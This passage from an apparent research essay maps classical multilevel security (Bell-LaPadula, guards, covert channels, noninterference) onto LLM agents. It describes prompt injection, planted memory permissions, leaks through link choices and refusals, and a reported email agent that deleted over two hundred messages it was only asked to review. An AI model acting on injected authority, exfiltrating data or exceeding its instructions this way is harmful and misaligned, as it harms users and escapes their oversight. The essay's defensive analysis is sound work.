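Bell (1988), in *Concerning "Modeling" of Computer Security*, answered that the model was a tool for analysing designs and was never meant to capture everything people mean by security. Designers who find an operation like System Z's in their plans have to decide whether they want it, and Bell described a case where they would. A forward observer, a soldier who watches the enemy from an advanced position, carries a computer on his back that, if capture is imminent, overwrites every file and then marks them all Unclassified. In the model this looks much like System Z, because the model represents the change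 of labels but not the overwriting that makes it harmless.

Bell distinguished two forms of tranquility. Under strong tranquility, file labels never change after the system starts. Under weak tranquility, a label changes only at the explicit request of someone with the authority to change it. Practical systems needed the weak form, so their security depended on who had that authority and how well they used it, which the two flow rules did not cover.

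An instruction hierarchy has the same gap. OpenAI's chain of command lets a user delegate authority to text that would otherwise have none, which amounts to changing its label. An email agent might interpret "handle my mail" as delegating the employee's authority to every message in the mailbox. It would then carry out a stranger's requests as if they were hers, without ever ranking a user's instruction above a developer's. It would obey the hierarchy as System Z obeys Bell-LaPadula. A test with two conflicting instructions and fixed roles might miss this mistake, because the agent makes it when deciding how much authority a text has.

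### Trusted subjects and guards

The term "trusted subject" originally referred to a person. In *Security Policies*, Anderson, Stajano and Lee use it for an authorised official who decides to declassify a document. On a computer, a program often had to carry out that decision, and the term came to cover programs too.

The classic example is a word processor. An intelligence analyst has a Top Secret report and must cut it down to a Secret version. The word processor has to read at Top Secret and write at Secret, which the ban on writing down forbids, so the system exempts it. The formal model allows for this by applying the ban only to a chosen set of processes, S′:

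if p is in S′ and p writes to f, then label(f) ≥ label(p).

Every process outside S′ is a trusted subject. According to Bell, the idea came from difficulties with an early prototype of a secure Unix system, for which the original rule was too simple.

"Trusted" here means that security depends on the program, whether or not the program deserves that trust. The flow rules don't specify what a trusted subject may do with its exemption, so a proof that the kernel enforces them doesn't show whether the word processor removes the right paragraphs. Leaks are concentrated in such programs because the kernel blocks the other direct routes. All information that legitimately has to move down goes through a trusted subject, which may also let other information through by mistake.

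Ordinary word processors were poorly suited to reviewing documents for release. Cryptosmith's *Observations on Multi-Level Security* notes that a Word file can still contain text that its owner tried to remove, and that copying and pasting sometimes carries deleted text into another file. An analyst could therefore approve a page that looked clean without noticing deleted text still in the file. One remedy was to convert the page into an image, which left the hidden text behind.

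A guard is a program that decides what may cross between networks. A guard from a Top Secret network to a Secret one might search each message for forbidden words and remove some passages. The blog post *Security Anti-Pattern* points out that the guard has to be exempt from the Bell-LaPadula policy. Guards that pass messages upwards can have a different weakness. They often contain a series of filters and a logging process that communicates with all of them. Because the logs must end up on the high side, data can bypass some of the filters by travelling through the logging process.

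Steven Bellovin met this problem at AT&T around the end of the 1990s, when he tried to build a multilevel system to control access to very sensitive internal data. In a statement printed in Neumann's *Exploratory Investigation of Hardware-Software for Highly Assured Multilevel Security (MLS)* (2024), he recalls giving up because the system needed guards "all over the place" to move material between levels. Too many people would have had to write too many modules, and he had no assurance that they would get them right. Bellovin compares security mechanisms to walls and doors. Engineers are fairly good at building walls, such as the boundary between a kernel and ordinary programs, but the doors through them cause most of the trouble. A security specialist at a large company once told him that its firewall was supposed to allow about 500 connections, and that there were probably another 500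 that nobody had authorised.

Email also needed an exception. Neumann's report includes recollections by Steve Lipner, who spent much of his career on multilevel systems. Under Bell-LaPadula, a user who wanted to send a less classified reply to a more classified message had to declassify the reply through an awkward procedure. Making this easier meant giving more code the ability to leak secrets. The Air Force added such a feature to the mail program on its Multics system at the Pentagon, and Lipner remembers doubting the claim that it added little to the trusted computing base.

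### When the user endorses a list

Suppose the employee tells her email agent, "Please do everything on Tomas's list." Tomas works for a supplier. In his message, he asks her firm to confirm Thursday's delivery, send him the new floor plan, and send copies of its three latest invoices to an address in his accounts department. An older email from somebody else appears below the list and contains other requests.

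The employee has endorsed the list, which means she has deliberately chosen to treat less trusted text as more trusted. Endorsement is the integrity counterpart of declassification. The agent would be of little use if it refused all such instructions, but it has to work out what this one covers. It presumably covers the three items on the list but not the older email below them. If an item links to a web page, the employee probably wants the agent to read the page but not follow instructions in it. If Tomas keeps his list in a shared document, he can also add an item after she has endorsed it, whereas the text of a declassified paper report stays the same.

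The hardest question is whether the user has approved sending the invoices, since the developer's rule forbids sending anything outside the firm until she has. On a broad reading, she approved all three emails when she endorsed the list. On a narrow reading, she only asked the agent to work through the list, and she must see what it is about to send before she can approve it. OpenAI's Model Spec lets her pass some authority to Tomas's text but doesn't settle which reading is right. The feasible-set rule used in training doesn't either, because it has no separate step for delegation.

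In most agents the model decides, after reading the list. Tomas's wording can therefore influence how much authority his own text receives. Li, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-Mem*, avoid this in a system for agent memory. They split stored text into single claims and give each one a kind, which describes what the claim would do if the agent adopted it. From weakest to strongest, the kinds are description, attribute, preference, rule and permission. Each claim also has an authority, which is the strongest kind its source can establish. The agent may use claim c only up to the level

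λ(c) = min(κ(c), α(c)),

where κ is its kind and α its authority. If a web page states that the firm has approved a supplier, the claim may have the form of a permission, but a web page only has the authority to establish a description. The agent may report what the page says but may not act as if the firm had given its approval.

A user can raise a claim's authority by asking the agent to keep it. If she says "keep the settings in this document", only the settings gain authority, and only up to the kind of authority she asked for. The step that checks for such a request reads her words and not the document, so nothing in the document can affect the result. This resembles weak tranquility in that authority changes only when someone entitled to change it asks. A model still has to work out which claims "the settings" covers.

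The same principle would help with Tomas's list. In her own sentence, the employee asks the agent to work through a list but doesn't mention sending invoices to anyone. A cautious agent would draft the email confirming the delivery time and the other two emails, then ask her to approve all three.

The agent is a trusted subject by construction, however carefully it treats endorsements. It reads text from every level, its tools act with the employee's access to the mailbox, and it can't do its job without breaking both the Biba and the Bell-LaPadula rules. The agent, which carries out nearly every operation, is outside S′ in the notation used for the word processor. The designers of multilevel systems tried to keep their trusted subjects few and small, but here the exemption covers an entire language model.

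### Models can judge meaning

There is a strong argument that the record of guards and trusted subjects does not apply to language models. Cryptosmith calls the removal of secrets from a document "almost impossible" to automate with access restrictions, because telling more sensitive material from less sensitive material takes "a certain level of intellect". Bellovin likewise describes the problem with guards as semantic. A filter can search for the word "submarine", but it won't detect that "the boat leaves on Tuesday" gives away the same secret. A language model might detect this, so if downgrading failed because software couldn't understand the text, language models may succeed at it.

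Models can make some of these judgements well. Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026), in *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, tested them on invented office histories involving purchasing, cybersecurity and finance. Each history contained permissions, later changes to them, and remarks by people with no authority to change them. A writer model read the history and wrote a memory. A second model, the executor, received a request with only that memory as context. The requests came in pairs that differed in one detail, which made one request authorised and the other unauthorised.

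When the writer saw the whole history at once and wrote in ordinary prose, the executor carried out 97.4% of the authorised requests and 1.3% of the unauthorised ones. A word filter could not have separated the two nearly as well. But the histories contained no attacks, and the writer could see who had said what.

Li and colleagues tested a harder case, where attackers try to plant false preferences, policies or permissions in an agent's memory through outside texts. They compared their own system, which assigns authority according to the source, with a language model that screens the text for attacks. The table shows how often the agent later endorsed or acted on a planted claim.

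| Model behind the agent | No defence | Screening by a language model | SAFE-Mem |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-terra | 26.7% | 24.2% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 49.8% | 48.2% | 6.2% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 10.9% | 10.5% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 41.1% | 32.8% | 1.9% |

Screening achieved little because the planted text often contains nothing suspicious. A sentence like "The firm has approved this product" does harm only if the agent later mistakes a web page's statement for the firm's own decision, and understanding the sentence better doesn't reveal who wrote it. The attacks came from a prepared collection, so SAFE-Mem's low figures may not hold against an attacker who adapts to it.

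*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) makes a broader case against relying on a model's intelligence. It compares prompt injection to SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form becomes part of a database command. Programmers dealt with that using parameterised queries, which pass the text to the database separately from the command, so the database doesn't have to recognise malicious text. The comparison works well for the origin of a text, which code can record, but less well for Tomas's list, because no query format can determine what the employee meant to delegate.

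SAFE-Mem uses ordinary records to establish where a sentence came from, and language models to extract the claims, classify them and work out what a request needs. The counter-argument is therefore partly right. A model can do work that the old guards couldn't do, provided that it doesn't also have to infer the source.

A model that judges each reply well on its own can still miss a leak that builds up over many replies. A government might be willing to release any one of its satellite photographs but not the whole collection, which would reveal its cameras' capabilities and its interests. Similarly, the email agent might reasonably tell one client that its messages get a same-day reply. But if it tells every client on the priority list the same thing, and gives everyone else a different answer, people who compared answers could reconstruct the list.

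### Secure parts in an insecure whole

Anderson and colleagues warn that connecting secure components does not necessarily produce a secure system. A small encryption device illustrates this. It has two secret inputs, H₁ and H₂, and generates a random bit R for each pair of input bits. It has a secret output, H₃, and a public one, L:

H₃ = R

L = H₁ ⊕ H₂ ⊕ R.

The symbol ⊕ compares two bits and gives 0 if they are the same and 1 if they differ. Because R is random and used only once, someone who sees only L learns nothing about the inputs, so the device can safely release L to the public. Now suppose that someone connects H₃ to H₂. Both are secret, so the connection doesn't break any flow rule. But H₂ now equals R, and

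L = H₁ ⊕ R ⊕ R = H₁.

The two copies of R cancel out, and the device publishes its secret input unencrypted. Anyone who had tested the device alone would have found it secure. Feedback of this kind causes most of the basic difficulties in combining secure components, and it is hard to avoid in real systems.

The cascade problem arises even without feedback. The Orange Book's grades limited how many levels one system could handle. A system graded B3, the second-highest grade, could generally handle Unclassified to Secret, or Confidential to Top Secret, but no system could handle both Unclassified and Top Secret material. Suppose that one B3 system handles Unclassified and Secret, another handles Secret and Top Secret, and the two are connected at Secret. Each system is within its limit, but together they connect Top Secret to Unclassified. An attacker who can defeat B3 protection twice can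 move a Top Secret file down to Unclassified.

Teams of agents can form similar chains. A firm might have one agent that reads incoming mail and writes notes, and another that pays bills and reads only the firm's notes. The first can't pay anyone and the second never sees a stranger's message, so each looks safe when tested alone. Together, they let a stranger's text influence the firm's payments. This may be worse than the original cascade, in which the attacker still had to defeat the second system. If the notes don't record that a request came from a stranger, the second agent has no reason to resist it. *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that the harnesses of coding agents can themselves raise a text's role when passing it from one component to another.

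### Authority that appears in memory

A single agent also hands text to itself. When a conversation grows too long for the model to process at once, the harness has the model write a summary and continue from that. In February 2026, with no attacker involved, an email agent lost its owner's instruction to confirm before acting when its harness condensed the conversation this way. Cerruti and colleagues report that the agent deleted more than two hundred messages it had only been asked to review.

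They use the term "endogenous authorization laundering" for failures in which the agent's own memory contains a permission that nobody gave. In one test case, a manager lets a buyer order lunches and coffee from a caterer for up to $6,000, and later restricts this to lunches. An accounting record then lists the caterer under "lunches and reception refreshments". The record has no authority over what the buyer may order, but the writer adds refreshments to the permission in memory. When a $6,000 order for refreshments arrives, the executor places it.

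The writers got good results when they had the whole history, but not when they had to update the memory one step at a time, seeing only the previous version and the latest messages. The table averages the results over the three subjects, with seven writers and two executors.

| How the writer produced the memory | Unauthorised requests carried out | Authorised requests carried out |
|---|---|---|
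| Prose, from the whole history | 1.3% | 97.4% |
| Prose, step by step | 14.9% | 90.2% |
| Structured records, from the whole history | 0.8% | 95.9% |
| Structured records, step by step | 27.7% | 94.5% |
| Structured records, step by step, rebuilt from the whole history every three steps | 4.3% | 96.0% |

Structured records, which have set fields for things like the permitted action and its source, did worst when updated step by step. Their advantage was that the researchers could compare each one with the true permissions. They split the risk of this kind of failure into two factors:

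P(failure) = P(F) × P(G | F).

Here F means that the memory wrongly shows a request as authorised, and G means that the executor carries it out. With step-by-step records, the first factor was as high as 45.4% and the second was 99.0%. When the researchers corrected the memory and changed nothing else, the executors carried out the unauthorised request in 1 of 390 trials.

These executors were already acting correctly on the information they had, so better training in the instruction hierarchy would not have helped them. Switching from one executor to the other changed the rate of unauthorised actions by less than one percentage point in each subject. The tests used invented cases and mostly open models, so the rates may differ in leading commercial agents. However, any model that receives only a false record has the same problem.

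The writers made two main kinds of mistake. Sometimes they treated a remark by someone without authority as a change of permission, as with the caterer. In other cases a genuine change never reached the memory, often because the software rejected the writer's badly formed update, and the old permission stayed in force. Repeating a cancelled permission made the first kind of mistake more likely. In one set of histories, the memory wrongly authorised 0.5% of the unauthorised requests when nobody repeated the cancelled permission, and 17.5% when two later messages did.

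Much as in the encryption device, output that was harmless by itself caused problems when it returned as input. After each request, the researchers added a line to the history recording what the executor had done, and had the writer update the memory from it. The writers created 171 permission records based only on the agent's own log, compared with 4 when the added lines had no content. The main damage was to legitimate work. After three rounds, the share of authorised requests that the executors carried out was 14.3 percentage points lower than in the comparison group, while unauthorised actions rose by less than three points.

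One remedy is to keep a record only if every source it cites had the authority to grant permission, which is close to the low water mark version of Biba's model. This filter cut unauthorised actions from 23.5% to 7.3%, but it also cut authorised ones from 93.1% to 53.2%, because it deleted records of valid permissions that also cited a colleague who lacked that authority. It still kept records that cited the right manager but misstated what she had allowed.

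An instruction to record only what an authorised approver had granted worked better in two of the three subjects. In finance, it reduced unauthorised actions from 45.9% to 11.8% without blocking more legitimate work. But in cybersecurity it raised them from 10.5% to 20.4%, because the writers produced more malformed updates and so missed genuine changes. Rebuilding the memory from the original messages helped in all three subjects, though the benefit could disappear quickly. In one small test on purchasing, the rate of unauthorised actions was 2.5% when the rebuild came after the last misleading messages, and 48.1% when two ordinary updates followed the rebuild.

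SAFE-Mem loses less information because it labels single claims instead of whole records, and restricts how the agent uses a claim instead of deleting it. Each claim inherits the lowest authority of any text the model was reading when it extracted the claim. The same rule applies to the agent's own answers when it saves them to memory. With GPT-5.6-terra, a stricter system that Li and colleagues tested was about as resistant to attack as SAFE-Mem (2.7%, compared with 2.6% for SAFE-Mem). But when users had explicitly asked the agent to remember something, the stricter system could recall it only 9.6% of the time, compared with 86.3% for SAFE-Mem.

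## Covert channels and unwanted influence

With careful labelling, a system can track a sentence from a stranger's email into an agent's memory and out again, but it can't track information conveyed in other ways, such as by how long the agent takes to reply or which web page it opens. Designers of multilevel systems mainly worried that secrets would leak through these covert channels. Agents also have the reverse problem, in which a stranger's text changes a decision without containing anything that looks like an instruction.

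### Leaks through a shared machine

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs someone else's program on her confidential data. The operating system stops the program from opening any file she hasn't given it, but the program may still pass her data to its owner. If the program gives wrong answers, she can use them to support a complaint, but a leak usually leaves no sign.

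Some of Lampson's routes were obvious, such as writing the data to a file in the owner's directory, but others were less so. The owner receives a copy of the customer's bill, so the program could hide a few bits in the amount. It could also send bits by opening and closing a file that the owner's program tries to open, since the attempt fails while the file is in use. Or it could vary its disk use, and the owner's program could detect the effect on the machine's speed.

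Lampson called the bill a "legitimate" channel because its purpose is to carry information. He reserved "covert channel" for things not meant to carry information, such as the load on the machine. The Orange Book's *A Guideline on Covert Channels* uses the term more broadly, for any channel a process can use to transfer information against the security policy. In a storage channel, one process changes something that another can read, such as whether a file exists. In a timing channel, one process changes how quickly the system responds to another. Any shared resource is therefore a possible channel if one program can affect it and another can detect the effect. A kernel that provably enforced the Bell-LaPadula rules on every file could still leak information through such channels.

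Forbidding the program to call any other program would stop the leaks, but Lampson thought this quite impractical, since even harmless-looking requests to the operating system can carry information. He proposed masking instead. The customer decides in advance what the program will put into every channel that outsiders can observe, including the bill, and the operating system enforces this, if necessary by slowing the program down or adding unnecessary disk activity. Because this could be inefficient, he suggested that customers who could accept some leakage might only limit each channel's capacity.

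### The one-bit-per-second limit

Limiting a channel requires finding it first, and Lampson doubted that there was a rigorous way to find every channel in even a moderately complex system. Richard Kemmerer's shared resource matrix, from 1983, made the search more systematic. Each row of the matrix stands for something that processes share, such as the amount of free disk space, and each column stands for an operation. The analyst writes R where an operation can detect the value and M where it can modify it. Creating a file gets both marks in the disk-space row, because it uses up space and fails if there is none. A Secret process could therefore fill the disk, and an Unclassified process could detect this by trying to create a file. The analyst also traces indirect routes. If one operation reads A and modifies B, any operation that reads B gets an R for A as well.

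The matrix is less informative for the email agent. The model reads everyone's text as a single sequence whenever it makes a decision, so nearly every cell is marked. The matrix would show that a stranger's message could affect the choice of recipient, but not whether it does or how much.

The Orange Book's guideline suggested bandwidth limits for covert channels that designers could find but not close. It considered rates above 100 bits per second high, because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed. Rates below 1 bit per second were acceptable in most settings. It also recommended that systems be able, where possible, to audit channels that might exceed 1 bit in ten seconds. It accepted some leakage because slowing a channel often slows the system for legitimate users too.

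Whether 1 bit per second is slow depends on the size of the secret. A satellite photograph of 10 megabytes would take about two and a half years to leak at that speed. A 128-bit encryption key would take about two minutes, and whoever has the key can read everything encrypted with it. Even at 1 bit every ten seconds, the threshold for auditing, the key would leak in 21 minutes. This is one reason armed forces and banks keep their keys in special-purpose hardware.

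Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, showed that capacity can be misleading in a more basic way. A channel's capacity is the highest rate at which it can carry information reliably in the long run. They described a channel without noise in which the first bit takes 1 tick of the clock, the second takes 2, the third takes 4, and so on. After n bits, the average rate is

n / (2ⁿ − 1) bits per tick,

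which falls towards zero as n grows, so the capacity is zero. Yet the channel carries a 4-bit message perfectly in 15 ticks. Moskowitz and Kang proposed adding a "small message criterion", which would state how long a message a system may leak, in how much time and with what accuracy. *A Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement* draws a similar distinction between systems that fail once a small, fixed amount of information gets out and systems that fail only if information keeps flowing out fast enough.

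### The NRL Pump

Moskowitz and Kang of the US Naval Research Laboratory (NRL) argued that many practical systems can never eliminate covert channels, because reliability depends on some of them. Bell-LaPadula lets a low system send data up to a high one. The low system also needs an acknowledgement that the data has arrived, or it may delete the only good copy. But an acknowledgement is a message from high to low, and a hostile program on the high side can send information down by varying the delay before each one.

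Their answer was the Pump, a device that stands between the two systems:

1. The low system sends a message. The Pump stores it and sends the acknowledgement itself.
2. The Pump delivers the message to the high system, and deletes its own copy once the high system has acknowledged it.
3. The Pump waits a random time before each acknowledgement to the low system, based on a moving average of the high system's recent response times.

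The Pump delivers the low system's messages reliably while revealing only roughly how fast the high system is working. A hostile program on the high system can still signal by shifting the average response time, so the covert channel stays open, but even a short message takes a long time to get through. When the two systems work at similar speeds, the Pump reduces performance only slightly.

Adding noise sometimes hurt performance more. Moskowitz and Kang also studied a database in which 15 users had to approve each update, so a high user could send a bit to a low one by approving or vetoing it. Random vetoes would hide the signal, but if each user vetoed 10% of updates at random, an update that no one objected to would need about five attempts on average. At 20%, it would need about 28.

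### Noninterference

In 1982 Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer proposed a definition of security that doesn't depend on a list of channels. Under noninterference, nothing that happens at the high level makes any difference to what people at the low level see. For a program with secret input s, public input p and public output f(s, p), the condition is

f(s, p) = f(s′, p) for all s, s′ and p.

If f includes everything that a low observer can detect, including delays, noninterference rules out covert channels. Bell-LaPadula is generally weaker because it does not stop them, according to lecture slides from Purdue University. However, Bell-LaPadula forbids a low user from copying one high file to another, while noninterference allows it because the user learns nothing by doing so.

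Noninterference also rules out implicit flows, in which a program reveals a value without copying it. Suppose a program sets x to 1 if a secret bit is 1, and to 0 otherwise. The program never copies the bit into x, so a tool that only tracks copied data misses the leak, but anyone who sees x knows the secret.

The condition can be too strict. An encrypted message changes when the secret changes, so it violates the equation, even though nobody without the key learns anything. Comparing probabilities instead of single outputs solves this. If the sender uses a random key only once, every possible encrypted message is equally likely, whatever the secret. The probabilistic version also suits language models, whose answers to the same input usually vary.

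### A version for the email agent

For integrity, the untrusted text takes the place of the secret. Let t be the trusted input, such as the developer's rules and the employee's request, and let u be the untrusted text. Let A be an action that needs protection, such as the choice of recipient. The condition is

P(A = a | t, u) = P(A = a | t, u′) for all a, t, u and u′.

The agent may choose at random, but the probabilities must be the same whatever the untrusted text says.

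Suppose the employee asks the agent to summarise the stranger's message and send the summary to her colleague Priya. The summary has to depend on the message, but the recipient should be Priya regardless of the message's contents. An agent that reads mail therefore cannot satisfy strict noninterference over all its output, and somebody has to decide which of its actions to protect.

Now suppose the message mentions that Priya has left the project and that Daniel has taken over. The agent looks up Daniel in the firm's directory and sends him the summary. This is an implicit flow because the stranger determined who received the summary, even though the message contained no instruction and Daniel's address came from a trusted source. A filter that looked for commands, or for addresses copied from the message, would not detect it.

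Deciding what to protect is harder when the employee asks the agent to answer routine messages. The agent has to read a message to tell whether it is routine, so the decision to reply depends on the stranger's text. A workable rule might let the message affect whether the agent replies and what it writes, but have the mail tool send any reply to the address the message came from, so that the stranger's text can't change where it goes. The wording would still need a secrecy rule, or the reply might mention the list of priority clients.

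Such rules cover only what the agent does directly. If the employee reads in the summary that a supplier has changed its bank details and updates the payment system herself, the stranger has influenced a payment through her.

A firm could test for interference by keeping the employee's request fixed, changing the stranger's message and running the agent many times with each version. This would reveal influence that a count of successful attacks would miss because nobody had thought of it as an attack, such as the effect of mentioning Daniel. If the agent chose Priya in all 1,000 runs with a given message, the firm could be 95% confident that this message changed the recipient less than about 0.3% of the time, but the result wouldn't apply to other messages.

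### Counting influence in bits

When influence can't be zero, it helps to measure it. Clarkson and Schneider, in *Quantification of Integrity*, define contamination as the amount of information about untrusted inputs that reaches trusted outputs. In the email agent's terms, it is the mutual information between the untrusted text and the protected action, given the trusted input:

C = I(U; A | T) = Σ P(t, u, a) log₂ [P(a | t, u) / P(a | t)].

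The sum runs over all combinations of trusted input, untrusted text and action. C measures how much an observer who knows the employee's request could learn about the stranger's text by watching what the agent does. C is zero if the text makes no difference to the action. Replacing "untrusted" with "secret" and "trusted" with "public" turns C into a standard measure of leakage, so the symmetry between Biba's model and Bell-LaPadula also holds for amounts of influence and leakage.

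Suppose that half the messages ask for the invoices and the other half are harmless. If the agent always sends the invoices when asked, and never otherwise, C is 1 bit. If it sends them for only 1% of the requests, C is about 0.005 bits, but the firm still loses its invoices once in every hundred attempts. C is an average and doesn't measure harm, and one bit is enough for "send" or "don't send". Like the Orange Book's limit, it is a poor guide when a small amount of information can do all the damage. It is better suited to comparing two designs, or to finding an action that depends on untrusted text when it shouldn't.

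Clarkson and Schneider treat lost information as a separate kind of damage, which they call suppression and which has no counterpart in secrecy. If a stranger's message leads the agent to leave a client's complaint out of the morning summary, the employee loses information that a correct summary would have given her.

The usual figures for prompt injection, such as OpenAI's 0.21% for Astra, count only successful attacks. They don't measure how much ordinary text from outsiders influences an agent's choice of recipient or any other protected action.

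### What an agent's choices reveal

Secrecy depends on what outsiders can learn from the agent's actions. An agent that opens one of k web pages reveals up to log₂ k bits to anyone who can see which page it opened. With 16 pages, that is up to 4 bits per step, so 32 steps could reveal a 128-bit key even if no request contained any part of it. These figures are upper bounds, which assume that the sender and receiver share a perfect code.

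*Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Liang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) measured what agents reveal during ordinary work. A website offered the agent links on different subjects and recorded which ones it opened. The site's owner saw no other traffic and didn't know what the user had asked. With four clearly different links, the owner could infer what the agent was looking for in 93.8% of cases. Accuracy fell to 50% with sixteen links, and to 13% when the sixteen subjects overlapped.

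Each choice therefore revealed less when there were more options. If the errors were spread evenly over the wrong answers, a choice among four links would carry about 1.6 of a theoretical 2 bits, and a choice among sixteen about 1.0 of a theoretical 4. At those rates, sending 128 bits would take about 82 choices among four links, or 122 among sixteen. Signals that relied on timing were even less accurate, at 58.6% with four options.

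Liang and colleagues found that an attacker could infer the subjects of questions and facts about users from a series of small choices made by an agent. They ran four agents with three models each on 500 questions from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and on 378 turns of conversation with 26 user profiles. They scored the attacker's guesses with F1, which combines the share of guesses that were right with the share of the correct answers that the attacker recovered, and equals 1 for a perfect result. The average was 0.89 for the subjects of the StackExchange questions and 0.80 for facts about the users. When they replaced the agent's choices with random ones as a control, the scores for the subjects of questions fell to about 0.1, so the information came from the choices.

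These averages exclude the 6% of StackExchange questions and 17% of conversation turns in which the agent never followed a usable series of links. The researchers also placed the link to the attacker's site on pages they knew the agents would visit early. A real attacker would first have to get a link onto such a page.

Four existing defences, including one that tracks the flow of sensitive information, lowered these scores by at most 0.03. They check for malicious instructions, secret content or actions that don't fit the task, and opening a relevant page involves none of these. The user would have had little reason for suspicion either, since one agent's answers still covered 87% of the concepts in the reference answers during the attack, compared with 93% without it.

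The researchers' own remedy resembles Lampson's masking. The software downloads everything a page links to, whatever the user has asked, and the agent then chooses among the local copies. When the agent needs anything else, the software mixes that request with random ones. F1 fell to 0.39 for both the questions and the user profiles. The attacker's guesses still included 91% of the correct subjects, but 71% of the guesses were now wrong. The agents fetched more than four times as many pages, the same kind of overhead Lampson expected from pointless disk activity.

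### A budget for outgoing messages

*An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) adopts the older assumption that an attacker already controls what the agent tries to send. Every outgoing text passes through one checkpoint, which removes or rewrites features that could hide data. The checkpoint also keeps a budget of hidden bits for each destination, which refills at a fixed rate. Suspicious messages use up this budget, and when it runs out, the checkpoint delays or cancels further ones.

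An agent can always convey one bit by sending a message or not sending it, so Metere aims to keep the rate of leakage low and measure what remains, rather than show that nothing can leak. The measure is the mutual information between the bits the attacker hides and the bits the receiver recovers. With every stage active, the remaining capacity was zero on all the text channels tested. Rounding message send times left about a fifth of the timing channel open, and sending messages at a steady pace closed it. One image channel could only be limited to 3 bits per image, because closing it would have ruined the images.

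The default settings make only changes that a reader wouldn't notice, and they log most other suspicious features without blocking them. These settings reduced capacity by an average of 60.2% on the text tests. Stricter settings risk altering legitimate messages, such as those with long blocks of code or carefully formatted tables. Metere's company develops the monitor. Metere also designed the test, so an attacker with a different method might do better.

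A budget also has the same weakness as the Orange Book's limit. If it refills at 128 bits a day, an attacker who can use all of it gets a 128-bit key every day. The tests also don't cover an agent's choice of page, which was the most effective channel in the study by Liang and colleagues.

### Refusals that inform

In a multilevel database, refusing a request can also leak information. Suppose a Secret user has assigned a cargo of missiles for Iran to a ship, and an Unclassified user looks up the same ship. If the database shows an empty hold, she may try to book another cargo. If it then rejects the booking without explanation, she learns that the ship is carrying something she isn't cleared to know about.

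Database designers dealt with this through polyinstantiation, which means keeping different versions of one record for different levels. In the American approach, the Secret user also enters a cover story, such as engine spares for Cyprus, for the Unclassified user to see. In the British approach, the Unclassified user sees that the cargo is "classified". This is simpler and avoids the mistakes people make when they act on a false record, but it reveals that there is a secret, and staff tend to need the highest clearance to do their work.

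The email agent has the same options when a client asks whether a rival is on the priority list. If the agent says "no" about unlisted firms and declines to answer about listed ones, declining reveals that a firm is listed. It could deny that anyone is on the list, but that would be lying. The safest policy is to decline in the same words whichever firm the client asks about, which is noninterference applied to a single answer.

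A trained model may follow that policy only most of the time. Suppose that 20% of the firm's clients are on the list, and that the agent declines 95% of questions about them but only 30% of questions about the others. After one refusal, the probability that the rival is on the list rises from 20% to

(0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 44%.

Developers can hope to keep the wording of a system prompt secret, but not all of its effects. If a model refuses to reveal its prompt, the user learns that there is something to reveal, and if it refuses only some questions about the prompt, she learns more. Even a model that never discussed its instructions would disclose something about them, because they exist to change what users see. A user who finds that a shop's assistant avoids every question about refunds can guess that it has a rule about refunds. Noninterference between the system prompt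 and the answers would mean that the prompt had no effect on them.

Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, measured a leak of this kind. An outsider asked a personal agent to tidy up a mixture of real and invented records, and the agent, protecting its user's data, revealed which records were real by declining to delete them. The researchers tried this and two other new attacks against a defence based on a detailed prompt. The new attacks exposed 43.8% to 75.6% of the private items, compared with 1.9% to 3.0% for the attacks the defence had been developed against. In a test with real Gmail and Notion accounts, the attack that relied on refusals exposed 34.7% of the items under a different prompt-based defence, and a check outside the model reduced this to zero.

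### Leaks without a hostile program

The older theory assumes that somebody on the secret side is trying to get information out. Lampson's program worked for its owner, and Bell and LaPadula had Trojan horses in mind. Channel capacity was a natural measure because a hostile sender and the receiver would agree on the best possible code. The agents studied by Liang and colleagues and by Shim and colleagues were not trying to leak information, and the outsider did all the interpreting.

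An honest agent leaks the facts that it uses, so the risk depends on which facts are relevant to its task, not on the channel's capacity. A child's illness affects which article about influenza is most useful, so the agent's choice of article can reveal the illness. The firm's encryption key has no bearing on that choice, which therefore reveals practically nothing about the key, however many articles there are. An agent that makes better use of what it knows about the user may reveal more. Removing malicious code, the classical remedy, would not prevent these leaks.

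A military early-warning radar is perhaps the closest precedent for an agent that sends emails and requests web pages. The secret part of the radar controls the pulses that reach the target, so in principle it could send the target many megabits per second. Nobody can close that channel without switching off the radar, so its builders have to trust the code. Similarly, blocking an agent's emails and page requests would remove the service the user wants. In Lampson's original terms, they are legitimate channels, like the bill a computing service sends its customer.

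After a successful prompt injection, the agent itself can act as the hostile program. It may try to send out whatever the attacker wants, including the key, so the channel's capacity matters again. The published tests cover this case only in part. Metere used purpose-built encoding programs rather than a hijacked model, and the agents in the page-choice tests weren't trying to signal. Neither study therefore shows how close a hijacked agent could come to sending 128 bits in 32 steps.

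The evidence on secrecy fits the older record fairly well. Ordinary actions and refusals both leak information, and inspecting the content of messages doesn't prevent this. These studies don't test the corresponding prediction for integrity, because they measured what gets out of an agent, not how much a message without instructions can change a protected action. The swap test with Priya and Daniel would be an easy way to start testing that.

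## Why people worked around multilevel systems, and what that predicts

The designers of multilevel systems worried about covert channels more than users did. Users complained that the rules got in the way of ordinary work, such as answering a message. Designers responded by adding exceptions, administrators changed the rules locally, and most buyers eventually did without multilevel systems. People who set the rules for agents that read mail and run commands for their users face similar pressure.

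### Replying at a lower level

In the Military Message Experiment, which ran from May 1977 to September 1979, staff officers at the headquarters of the US Pacific command in Hawaii used a system called SIGMA to read, draft and file military messages. SIGMA ran on an ordinary operating system, but its designers gave it the interface it would have needed on a secure kernel because they wanted to learn how multilevel security rules affected its users.

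*Military Message Experiment* (Wilson, Goodwin and Bersoff, 1982) describes an early design that allowed no exceptions to the ban on writing down. An officer who wanted to send a Confidential answer to a Secret message couldn't use the automatic reply command, which filled in the addressees, subject and references. Users made it clear that this was unacceptable, so the designers added a trusted process that could write down and had the officer choose a level for each reply.

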